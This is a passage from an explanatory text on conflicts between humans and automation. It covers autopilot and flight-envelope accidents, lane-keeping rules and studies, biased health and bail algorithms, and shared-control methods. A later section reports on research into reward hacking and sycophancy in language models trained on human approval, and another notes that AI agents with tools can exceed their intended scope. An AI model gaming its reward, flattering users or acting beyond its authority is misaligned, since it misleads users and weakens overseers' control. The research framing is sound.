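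The first officer could feel the opposition, since pushing the wheel took unusual force. The captain couldn't feel it until he took over, 14 seconds after the autopilots disengaged. The force did not directly indicate that the stabiliser was moving. Airbus had designed a sound to accompany any long stabiliser movement. The British authorities asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command. Indicators on the central pedestal still showed the movement, but they were outside the pilots' normal view in a dark cockpit.

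In three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, a pilot had also pushed or pulled against the automatic system until the aircraft was badly out of trim. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel in go-around mode, if the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground. Airbus classed the modification as recommended, and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None went for repair before the accident. The investigators believe that the modification would have prevented the dangerous trim. The French and other authorities made it mandatory afterwards.

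### A protection that prevented a soft landing

Designers sometimes build automation to override the operator. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and a stall close to the ground leaves little room to recover. The Airbus A320's computers therefore limit this angle however far the pilot pulls back the sidestick, a small lever that replaces the control wheel. A pilot avoiding a hillside can pull fully back without having to judge where the stall begins.

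On 7 February 2001, this protection worked against two pilots landing an Iberia A320 at Bilbao with 143 people on board. The aircraft was descending through strong gusts, and both pilots pulled back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, but the nose did not rise. The aircraft hit the runway at about 1,200 feet per minute, its nose gear collapsed and the damage was too costly to repair. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, apparently during the evacuation. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the Spanish investigators' report, concludes that the accident happened because the protection activated under a combination of gusts and pilot inputs that the designers had not considered.

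With the flaps fully extended, the protection came on when an anticipated angle of attack exceeded 12 degrees:

anticipated angle = actual angle + *f* × rate of change of the angle

The factor *f* was 0 when the stick was less than 5 degrees back, rose steadily between 5 and 10 degrees, and was 1 beyond 10 degrees. If the actual angle is 9 degrees and rising at 3.5 degrees per second, the anticipated angle with the stick 5 degrees back is 9 degrees, and the protection stays off. With the stick 10 degrees back, the anticipated angle is 12.5 degrees and the protection comes on, so pulling harder to raise the nose could make the computers start limiting it.

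Airbus had added the rate term to catch violent manoeuvres early, but a gust can also raise the angle of attack quickly. At Bilbao the actual angle of attack never went above 10 degrees. The computers added the two pilots' inputs together, and the sum soon exceeded 10 degrees of stick deflection. CIAIAC considers that the protection would probably have stayed off if just one pilot had pulled back.

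Once the protection was on, the pilots could turn it off only by pushing the stick forward, the opposite of what they needed to do just above a runway. The protection also lowered the nose when it detected a loss of speed, to damp a slow oscillation between speed and height. A change in the wind had just reduced the aircraft's speed, which may have produced a nose-down command as it reached the runway.

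Both pilots and designers wanted to avoid a stall and a hard landing. The accident was partly a conflict of perception, because the protection relied on a wrong forecast and would have stayed off with a correct one. But its activation formula also ignored the aircraft's height and how fast it was approaching the ground. If the gust really had raised the angle past 12 degrees for a moment, the protection would have limited how far the nose could rise in the same way, whether the runway was 50 feet below or 5,000. Even with a better forecast, someone has to decide how much risk of a stall is acceptable to avoid a hard impact.

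Airbus's new software removed the rate term and, below 200 feet, allowed the protection to switch off without a forward push once the pilot relaxed the stick and the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees below the threshold. The software kept the limit on the angle of attack. Removing that limit would have helped at Bilbao but exposed other crews to stalls. The filter in the F-16 workload simulations involved a similar trade-off.

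A similar protection was active in 2009, when US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator's (FAA) account, states that the protection inhibited the captain's attempt to raise the nose before touchdown. The angle of attack really was high this time, rising from about 8 to 13 degrees, so this case is closer to a conflict of objectives than Bilbao. The US accident investigators (NTSB, 2010) found that pilots would benefit from training on how the protection can weaken their inputs. Such training doesn't give pilots more authority, but pilots who expect a weaker response can plan for it, for instance by keeping more speed.

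### The 737 MAX and a false angle of attack

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the stabiliser again worked against the pilots, this time because an automatic function called MCAS used it to push the nose down. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* reports that Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which gave erroneous information, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

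AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the Lion Air sensor was off by 21 degrees. MCAS was responding to a state the aircraft was not in, and would not have pushed the nose down if the reading had been correct, so this was mainly a conflict of perception. At Nagoya, investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the accident, so replacing a sensor would have made no difference.

On the flight before the accident, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They ended the conflict without correcting the false reading by switching off the stabiliser's trim system, and they landed. They did not fully report what had happened, so the next crew did not know about it. The next crew faced repeated MCAS activations along with several alerts and many radio calls.

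The damage a false sensor reading can do depends on how much authority the automation acting on it has. Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, acts only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never commands more than pilots can override with the control column. The first change makes a false reading less likely to activate MCAS, and the other two limit the harm if one does. Those two limits work without determining whether the pilots or the automation is correct, so they would also restrain an automated system that had correct sensor data but a different goal from the pilots.

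### What flight recorders show about aims

Flight recorders give better evidence of the automation's goal than of the crew's. For the Nagoya accident, the recorded data and the autopilot's design show which path the autopilot was following, and a computer simulation closely reproduced the stabiliser's movement. For the Bilbao accident, Airbus ran a simulation with the recorded stick positions and the estimated wind, and it reproduced the aircraft's behaviour. Earlier software without the rate term did not reproduce that behaviour.

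The crew's aims are harder to determine. The Nagoya captain said, "Disengage it", and the investigators thought he most likely meant go-around mode, though he may have meant the automatic throttle. They also left open whether he ordered the autopilots on, engaged them himself or learned of them only later. These details don't affect the accident's classification as a conflict between landing and climbing, since both pilots were clearly continuing the approach, but they do affect any explanation of why the pilots kept pushing.

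Accident reports also cannot show how common such conflicts are, although they are good evidence that a mechanism exists. A crew that notices the wrong mode after two seconds and disconnects the autopilot probably leaves no public record. The accidents are cases in which the conflict lasted, the aircraft was low or the crew's recovery failed.

### How hard a driver may have to push

The Airbus modification disconnects the autopilot when the pilot's force passes a threshold. Rules for cars give the driver a more general right to override. Under an earlier text of UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, published on EUR-Lex, the driver can override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action. The example given is avoiding an unforeseen object in the road, which is a conflict of perception, but the right also covers a driver who prefers a different line. The car therefore does not have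 to work out why the driver is overriding it.

An amendment issued by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, adds a limit of 50 newtons on the effort needed to override an emergency steering function, which steers to avoid or reduce a collision. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, this is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. The largest increase in conflict torque that Ghys measured when drivers had the wrong reference path was 0.75 newton-metres. The limit ensures that a driver can override the function in an emergency, but a system could stay far below it and still be tiring to drive against every day.

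According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, a later change to Regulation 79 has been in force since 22 September 2024. It separates the regulation's scope from that of a UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, so some newer steering assistants may have to meet different requirements. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) covers emergency lane-keeping systems. GlobalAutoRegs records that Australia proposed in 2024 to base a new UN regulation on that EU regulation.

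### Assistance that stays on while the driver steers

A limit on force does not determine what the system does after the driver overrides it. Some cars switch off lane centring as soon as the driver steers. Others have cooperative steering, which lets the driver move within the lane and continues to help. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, checks for cooperative steering when it rates partial automation (systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises). In its test, a driver gently moves the car from one side of the lane to the other. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped centring the car.

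IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of these four makers' systems. The participants watched videos filmed from the driver's position and said what they would do. When the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was steady but touching the lane line, owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel. When the trailer was weaving, they were 48 per cent less likely. They were also more willing to steer to one side, by 26 per cent for the steady trailer and 29 per cent for the weaving one.

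Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to keep reactivating the system. After a Tesla system switches off, the driver has to turn it on again. If Mueller is right, automation can influence drivers without ever resisting their steering. A driver who wants more room from a lorry may stay in the lane centre to avoid restarting the assistant, and a record of steering torques would show no conflict.

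Most participants believed their system stayed on when they steered, even if it did not. Knowing how the system was designed therefore can't by itself explain the difference in their answers, although they may have learned from experience without being able to describe it. Each group included one hands-on system and one hands-free system, so this feature is less likely to explain the difference. But people chose which make to buy, and owners of different makes may already have had different habits. Participants also said in a survey what they intended to do, and they may act differently when overtaking a real trailer.

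### Why drivers switch assistance off

Drivers can also end a conflict by switching the assistance off for good, though fewer now do so with lane systems. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reported that nearly half of such systems were off. In a 2024 study, IIHS researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles at dealerships around Washington, D.C. Of those with lane departure warning and prevention, 87 per cent had it on, compared with 51 per cent in a similar study eight years earlier, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*.

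This increase could mean that the systems' paths now suit drivers better, but there are other explanations. Fleet Management Weekly's *Fewer Drivers Are Opting Out of Lane Departure Prevention* (2024) quotes Aimee Cox, the study's lead author, as saying that newer designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Less annoyance may reflect a smaller conflict, but making a system harder to turn off raises the share of active systems without changing what any driver wants. Counting the systems left on also misses drivers who steer against an active system and those who have learned to let it choose the car's path.

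Speed warnings show the conflict of objectives more clearly. A driver who exceeds the limit by accident benefits from a warning, but for one who knows the limit and wants to go faster, even a correct warning is only a nuisance. Among the same vehicles, visual speed warnings were on in 70 per cent of the cars that had them, but audible ones in only 14 per cent. Both kinds give the driver much the same information, so drivers seem to object more to the insistence of the sound than to the information. Some may keep the sound off to avoid false alarms and others to speed undisturbed, but the switch position does not show which.

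IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* suggests that carmakers could start with a visual warning and use sound or vibration only if the driver does not slow down. Drivers who respond to the visual warning would then avoid the sound or vibration. It also suggests turning speed assistance back on every time the car starts, whatever the driver chose last time. This would give whoever sets the default some control over the decision about speed, and the share of cars with the warning on would then be even weaker evidence of drivers' preferences.

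Claims Journal (2025) reported on an IIHS survey of nearly 3,500 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, which alerts drivers who seem distracted or drowsy. Of these owners, 87 per cent kept it on for most or all drives. The few who turned it off complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*. DriverFocus does not steer, so these owners could not have been objecting to its path. The same complaint about a lane system would therefore be weak evidence that its reference path was wrong.

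### Whether the assistance prevents crashes

Preventing many crashes would be a reason to accept some conflict between a system and the driver. IIHS estimated that lane departure warning could be relevant to 23 per cent of fatal crashes, but this estimate did not establish how many crashes the warning had prevented. In 2017 the institute noted that lane systems, unlike front crash prevention, had not been shown to reduce insurance claims. The comparison was hard to interpret at the time, partly because many drivers had switched the lane systems off.

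Researchers at IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. One of them, Jessica Cicchino, compared Rogues with and without Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark, and the cars with the system were also more likely to have better headlights. Other IIHS research had found that such headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 per cent. For BMWs, she could compare only lane departure crashes, because the cars with partial automation also had more advanced front crash prevention.

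## Proxy objectives in decision systems that people can override

A lane-keeping assistant steers unless the driver prevents it, but many systems in hospitals and courts only produce a score or a recommendation, and a doctor or judge makes the decision. This isn't shared control as Abbink and colleagues define it, because the automation doesn't act. But the recommendation still depends on an objective that somebody chose, and the doctor or judge may be pursuing a different one. The conflict then appears as an override, a decision that goes against the recommendation.

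### Two reasons for the same override

Suppose a judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If a missed court date does harm *c*, jailing does harm *d*, and *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss the date, release is the better choice when

*p* × *c* < *d*, or *p* < *d* ÷ *c*

A risk tool estimates a 30 per cent chance (*p*) that a defendant will miss his court date. Its designers set the ratio of the harm of jail to the harm of a missed court date (*d* ÷ *c*) at 0.25, and the tool recommends jail because *p* is higher than that ratio. One judge agrees with the ratio but has just heard that the defendant's sister will drive him to court, and lowers the estimate to 20 per cent. Another judge accepts the 30 per cent but thinks jail does more harm, and puts the ratio at 0.4. Both release the defendant, and the court records the same override. Giving the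 tool the information about the sister would end its conflict with the first judge but not with the second.

A torque sensor measures how hard a driver resists, but an override shows only that a judge disagreed, whether they narrowly disagreed or found the recommendation absurd. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a judge may follow a recommendation they doubt to avoid having to justify departing from it.

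### A health score that predicted cost

Overrides may reveal little about a faulty objective, as the following case shows. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm used the next year's medical spending as a proxy for need.

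Cost was a convenient proxy for a patient's needs, just as the lane centre is a convenient target for a steering controller. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explains that cost summarises those needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

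The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explain that less is spent on patients who can't get treatment. A more accurate prediction of cost would therefore not have corrected the scores. Cost tracked need unequally before anyone made it a target, so the problem did not depend on hard optimisation, as it does in Goodhart's law.

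Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms on the same hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each algorithm scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
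| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing cost with illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The article's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but that figure comes from a simulation rather than a trained algorithm. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill.

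The table also shows that a hospital may have to choose between saving money and helping the sickest patients, and better data can't settle that choice. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the algorithm that predicts illness finds fewer of the expensive patients. For a hospital that mainly wants savings, cost is close to the real objective. Such a hospital conflicts with a doctor who wants to help the sickest patients, much as the van's owner conflicts with its driver.

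Doctors could have corrected some of the bias. The system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to doctors for consideration. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.83). Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

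The doctors did not necessarily share the algorithm's objective. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and the doctors may not have known whose scores were too low. The system did not prompt them to consider anyone below the 55th percentile. A sick patient with low bills could fall below that cutoff, leaving the doctor no recommendation to override.

### What changed after the discovery

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the method unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. These figures measure bias in the scores, and the article does not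 report whether patients' health improved.

Later work has tried to catch bad targets before anyone uses them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a tool called AEquity on the same kind of data. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, the tool could help identify which of the three targets in the table would reduce the bias most. A hospital could run this check before building a full system, but only on targets that someone has already proposed.

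*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-cost case to study which inputs an algorithm should use. Some inputs affect the proxy, cost, without affecting the goal, which is to identify need. Patients who live far from a hospital may use less care without being healthier, so an algorithm that predicts cost could give them lower scores because of the distance. Removing distance would make the cost predictions worse but might make the scores a better guide to need.

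*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and accidental injury were significant predictors. Neither is relevant to predicting strokes, but both are signs that a patient uses a lot of health care. Answering the checklist's question takes someone who knows how patients come to receive care.

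### When a judge weighs outcomes that the algorithm leaves out

The health-cost study could compare the scores with patients' actual illnesses, but when judges disagree with an algorithm, researchers may not know everything the judges were trying to achieve. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias, where a payoff is any result that matters to the person deciding. If an algorithm predicts one payoff and a judge weighs several, the algorithm can outperform the judge on that one and still recommend worse decisions overall.

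Suppose a judge has to jail one of two defendants. One has a 30 per cent chance of missing court and is the only carer for two children. The other has a 25 per cent chance and lives alone. An algorithm that predicts only missed court dates would recommend jailing the first. A judge who jails the second accepts five percentage points of extra risk to keep the children with their carer. Researchers who counted only missed court dates would record this decision as a mistake.

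Kleinberg and colleagues warn against this inference in sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. They studied bail instead because the law limits what judges may consider. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The law gave a standard for evaluating both the judges and the algorithm, which is missing when a driver and a driver-assistance system disagree about how much room to leave.

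In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on the records of defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges had not seen its predictions, so the study measures disagreement rather than overrides. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released then failed to appear in court. The judges may have predicted the risk poorly, or they may have known it and considered jail worse.

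Kleinberg and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned largely by who was working that day. If strict judges differed only in how much risk they would accept, they would jail the same people as lenient judges, plus the next riskiest. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more people than the most lenient fifth. All of these additional defendants could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third did, which a different risk threshold cannot explain.

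Other payoffs could still explain it, so the study checked two likely ones. In simulations, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce missed court dates, racial disparities in jail and violent crime together. This approach would lead to about 25 per cent fewer missed court dates with the same number of releases, or about 42 per cent fewer people in jail with the same rate of missed dates.

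Another test used an algorithm trained to predict the judges' usual decisions from defendants' records. Releasing first the defendants it predicted judges were most likely to release gave much better results than the judges' actual decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from their own pattern, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, added noise rather than useful information. This is good evidence about predicting missed court dates, but it would be weaker in a court that allowed judges to consider the children in the example, because a departure made for their sake would also look like noise.

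The simulations also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using similar defendants whom judges did release. The results held up under fairly extreme assumptions about what the records omitted. Any record of overrides has the same kind of missing data. A court can see whether a defendant released against a tool's advice returns, but not whether one jailed against its advice would have returned, so errors of excessive caution are harder to detect.

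### How people respond to advice they doubt

Evidence from New York City suggests that some judges make mistakes, but it does not show that every disagreement is a mistake. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, from Courthouse News, reports an estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. The other judges may also make errors, but private information or different preferences could explain their decisions too.

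An algorithm's advice can change a person's decision without bringing it closer to the algorithm's objective. The hospital checklist cites a study of written cases in which risk scores moved judges in opposite directions for affluent and poor defendants. It also cites evidence that a model's errors misled pathologists. When the override rate is low, people may therefore be accepting some advice they should override.

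Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, examine "reasonable disagreements", in which a person and an AI system reach different conclusions, each with a justification. They consider teams with clear high-level goals, so the two sides may agree on the goal but differ over how to interpret the evidence or carry out the task. They argue that definitions of conflict based on control inputs, like those used for steering, may miss such disagreements.

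Matthews and colleagues theorize that how people respond to a disagreement with a system depends on how they understand the system. Someone who sees it as a tool will treat the disagreement as a technical matter and check the data and the method. Someone who sees it as a teammate may feel unsupported or think the system has overstepped its role, and more data may not settle that. The researchers describe the theory as preliminary because there is little evidence yet about conflicts with humanlike systems.

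Research on older automation supports the simpler prediction that people often respond to conflict with a system by ignoring it and relying on their own judgement. They then lose its help when it is right. Ignoring the system can also make the records look better. If a hospital counts only the recommendations that doctors open, a doctor who stops opening them will no longer register any overrides, much as a driver who switches off a lane assistant no longer steers against it.

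### Language models trained on approval

People can also ignore or reject a chatbot's answer, but their approval may already have shaped what it says. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey what goes wrong when these scores fail to match what people actually want. They define the proxy gap as

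Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the user's request, *y* is the answer, *r*\* is the intended reward and *r̃* is the proxy reward. A gap of the same size for every answer would do no harm, because the best answer would still score highest. The trouble comes when the gap differs between answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The usual formula for learning from comparisons is

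chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one of the same length 75 per cent of the time, correctness is worth about 1.1 points. If they prefer the longer of two equally correct answers 60 per cent of the time when it has one extra paragraph, that paragraph is worth about 0.4 points. If the reward model adds 0.4 points for every further paragraph, a wrong answer that is three paragraphs longer than a correct one will score about 0.1 points higher. The raters might never have chosen the wrong answer, but the model has extended their small preference for length beyond the answers they compared.

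Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. When this penalty is weaker, a small error in the reward has a larger effect on the chatbot's answers. At the mathematical optimum, rewarding a wrong answer by 0.1 more than the correct one multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

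Besides excess length, the survey describes sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Users are unlikely to reject an answer that confirms what they already think, so fewer rejections could mean worse advice, just as low torque can mean that a driver has given up.

Wang and colleagues also propose a general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward model's single score has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, can receive the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They call reward hacking an inevitable result of optimising under such limits. This is too strong as a general rule, since the formal results discussed earlier include proxies that are safe for a short list of policies. However, a language model can choose among vastly more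 answers than any such list contains.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

One recent remedy is to treat the proxy as only correlated with the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that this correlation, *r*, is known under a reference policy, such as current practice. Many possible true rewards fit that assumption, and their method chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

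With rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the guaranteed improvement is

*r* × *E* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *E*²)

Here *E* is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its choices differ from the reference policy's. The first term counts the proxy reward in the policy's favor, and the second subtracts the possible loss that the proxy doesn't measure.

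Suppose a system currently uses four replies equally often. The proxy scores two at +1 and two at −1, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.6. One new policy uses both high-scoring replies equally often, and another always uses just one of them. Both policies have an average proxy reward of 1. For the first policy, χ² is 1, so the second term disappears and the guaranteed improvement is 0.6. For the second, χ² is 3, and the formula gives 0.6 − 0.8 × √2, or about −0.53, because relying on a single reply risks choosing one that the proxy badly overrates.

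An earlier method, ORPO, also penalises departures from the reference policy, but it doesn't subtract *E*² inside the square root. It therefore penalises the policy that uses both good replies, even though that policy can't do worse than current practice under any reward that fits the assumptions. Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five simulated environments. Their method had better worst-case results throughout, and across a wide range of correlations its average rewards were higher and varied less.

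These results support the method within its assumptions. Designers must choose a correlation without seeing the true reward, and too high a value makes the guarantee unreliable. The method also gives no protection in situations the reference policy never encounters, so a policy that enters them could do arbitrarily badly. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets designers see which weights would do the most damage. This version would not have revealed an unmeasured feature, such as access to care in the health-cost case.

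### When an AI agent acts for its user

An AI agent can carry out tasks as well as recommend them. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, discuss a personal assistant that manages someone's calendar and email. The user may let it move a routine appointment but not cancel an important meeting. The agent's authority then consists of the decisions it may make alone, and the agent has to know when to act, ask, wait or hand back control.

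Earlier research on transferring control offers rules for weighing the quality of a decision against delay and interruption. In a simple version, the assistant asks the user when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the loss from asking. If asking takes a minute of the user's time, a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that would waste ten minutes doesn't justify a question, but the same chance of one that would waste ten hours does.

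This rule depends on the assistant's estimate of how badly a decision could affect the user, which is another proxy. If the assistant treats a family dinner as a routine appointment, it will move the dinner without asking. The user would most want to override such a decision, but learns of it too late. Asking for approval more often only partly solves the problem. Mirsky and colleagues point out that frequent requests burden users, and that handing over a decision does little good if the person lacks the time or knowledge to make it. An agent with access to tools can also exceed its intended scope before anyone can stop it.

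They recommend investigation when a fact is uncertain, discussion when plans compete, and possibly negotiation when interests conflict. This fits the distinction between perception and objectives. A single recommended schedule for several people can hide whose priorities prevailed. Corrections are also ambiguous, because a user who reverses a change may object to that change alone, to the assistant's idea of the goal, or to its making such changes at all. The same ambiguity arose when the robot arm treated a correction of the mug's tilt as a preference about height.

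### What the steering models can and cannot explain

Different weights have much the same effect in a courtroom as in a car. The ratio *d* ÷ *c* in the bail example plays the same role as the weights in a steering controller's cost function. Decision systems can also omit terms, just as controllers can. The health score had no term for illness that produced no bills, and the robot arm's cost function had no term for the operator's sense of control.

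Doctors and developers also adapt, but more slowly and by other routes. Doctors may learn over months which scores to ignore, and developers may retrain an algorithm on decisions its scores helped produce. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) warn that an algorithm trained on radiologists' immediate diagnoses may not capture their considered judgement. An algorithm trained on hurried overrides could likewise learn the effects of haste along with the doctors' expertise.

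The force calculations do not apply here. The autopilot at Nagoya kept trimming while the pilot resisted, but a recommendation does not push harder when someone rejects it. Release and jail have no point between them where opposing efforts could balance, and in most cases the person and the system do not act on a common physical state. Overriding one patient's score leaves the next patient's score unchanged. But when a programme is full, a doctor who enrols one patient displaces another, who may never know there was a disagreement.

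## Methods for resolving a conflict of objectives

A driver and a steering assistant with different aims have to settle on one wheel angle while the car is moving, whereas a doctor who rejects a risk score can move on to the next patient. Engineers have proposed several ways to resolve the steering conflict.

| Method | What it measures | What it changes | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
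| Goal yielding | Opposition between the two inputs | The automation's reference | The automation knows the person's reference | It follows an operator who is mistaken |
| Adaptive authority | Stiffness, force or torque | Each side's share of control | Whoever pushes harder should lead | The stronger side wins, right or wrong |
| Inferring the objective | The operator's actions during the task | The automation's cost function | The operator acts almost optimally | It mistakes the automation's influence for the operator's wish |
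| Uncertainty about the objective | Instructions and corrections, or the designers' choice of reward | How readily the automation defers | The true objective is among those it considers | It confidently ignores a correction |
| Firm limits | Distance, speed or force | The range of permitted actions | The limit is right and the sensors work | It blocks good actions along with bad ones |

Adaptive authority and firm limits usually leave both objectives unchanged and affect only which one prevails. The other methods change the automation's objective.

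### Goal yielding

In the point-mass simulation, the two sides kept pushing because neither changed its target. Varga and colleagues remove the gap with a rule that moves the automation's reference towards the person's at every step:

new *r*ₐ = (1 − λ)*r*ₐ + λ*r*ₕ, with λ = η*c*

Here *c* is the conflict index, between 0 and 1, and η is the yielding rate, which they set to 0.02. When the conflict is close to its maximum, the automation's reference closes about 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each step. With steps of 0.025 seconds, the gap shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in about 1.2 seconds and to 5 per cent in about 3.7 seconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 24 metres in 1.2 seconds, so this rate would suit a disagreement about lane position better than one about a sudden obstacle.

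Because the index as printed never falls below 0.5, a flaw described earlier, the automation would give up its reference even when the two commands agreed, though only half as fast.

The rule needs the person's reference, which the simulation supplies. In a real machine, the operator might enter it through an interface. But Varga, Inga and Hohmann (2022), in *Limited Information Shared Control*, point out that in practice human goals are neither available nor exactly predictable. Their controller does not need to know these goals. It steers a large vehicle while a person operates the arm mounted on it, and it uses a weighted sum of the operator's and controller's inputs as an indirect indicator of the part of the system it cannot measure. Engineers set the weights in a test area or simulator where they can measure everything. A study with sixteen people supported the approach, but the indicator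 would be less reliable if an operator behaved differently outside the test area.

Goal yielding also always favours the person. If a distracted driver heads for a pedestrian and the assistant steers away, the strong opposition makes the assistant quickly adopt the driver's path. The wider framework Varga and colleagues describe allows for this problem. In one of their examples, an operator keeps steering a robot into the same object, and a mediator gives more weight to the automation's collision-free path. The rule they simulated cannot do this because it doesn't measure which side is right.

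The rule also never restores the automation's original target. If the driver swerves briefly and then lets go, the assistant keeps whatever target it had adopted by then. Designers could store the original target and return to it once the driver stops resisting, but they would then need to decide how long the driver's preference should apply.

### Shifting authority

An automated controller can keep its goal but vary how firmly it pursues that goal. *Learning and Leveraging Conventions in the Design of Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (Izadi and Ghasemi, 2023) simulates a driver and an assistant that both detect an obstacle but choose opposite sides, and compares three ratios of stiffness. The table applies those ratios to the earlier steering-wheel example, in which the driver and the automation aim for 10 degrees in opposite directions and the driver's stiffness is 1 newton-metre per radian.

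| Motor's stiffness | Resting angle of the wheel | Torque from each side |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the driver's | 8.2° the driver's way | 0.03 newton-metres |
| Equal to the driver's | 0° | 0.17 newton-metres |
| Ten times the driver's | 8.2° the motor's way | 0.32 newton-metres |

The simulated car behaved in the same way. With a soft motor, it stayed near the driver's path and the torque was low. With equal stiffness, it hit the obstacle. With a stiff motor, it followed the automation's path against high torque from the driver. Changing the stiffness determines whether the driver or the automation prevails, and it avoids the dangerous middle path. However, the two still aim for opposite sides of the obstacle, so the conflict returns if the stiffness becomes equal again.

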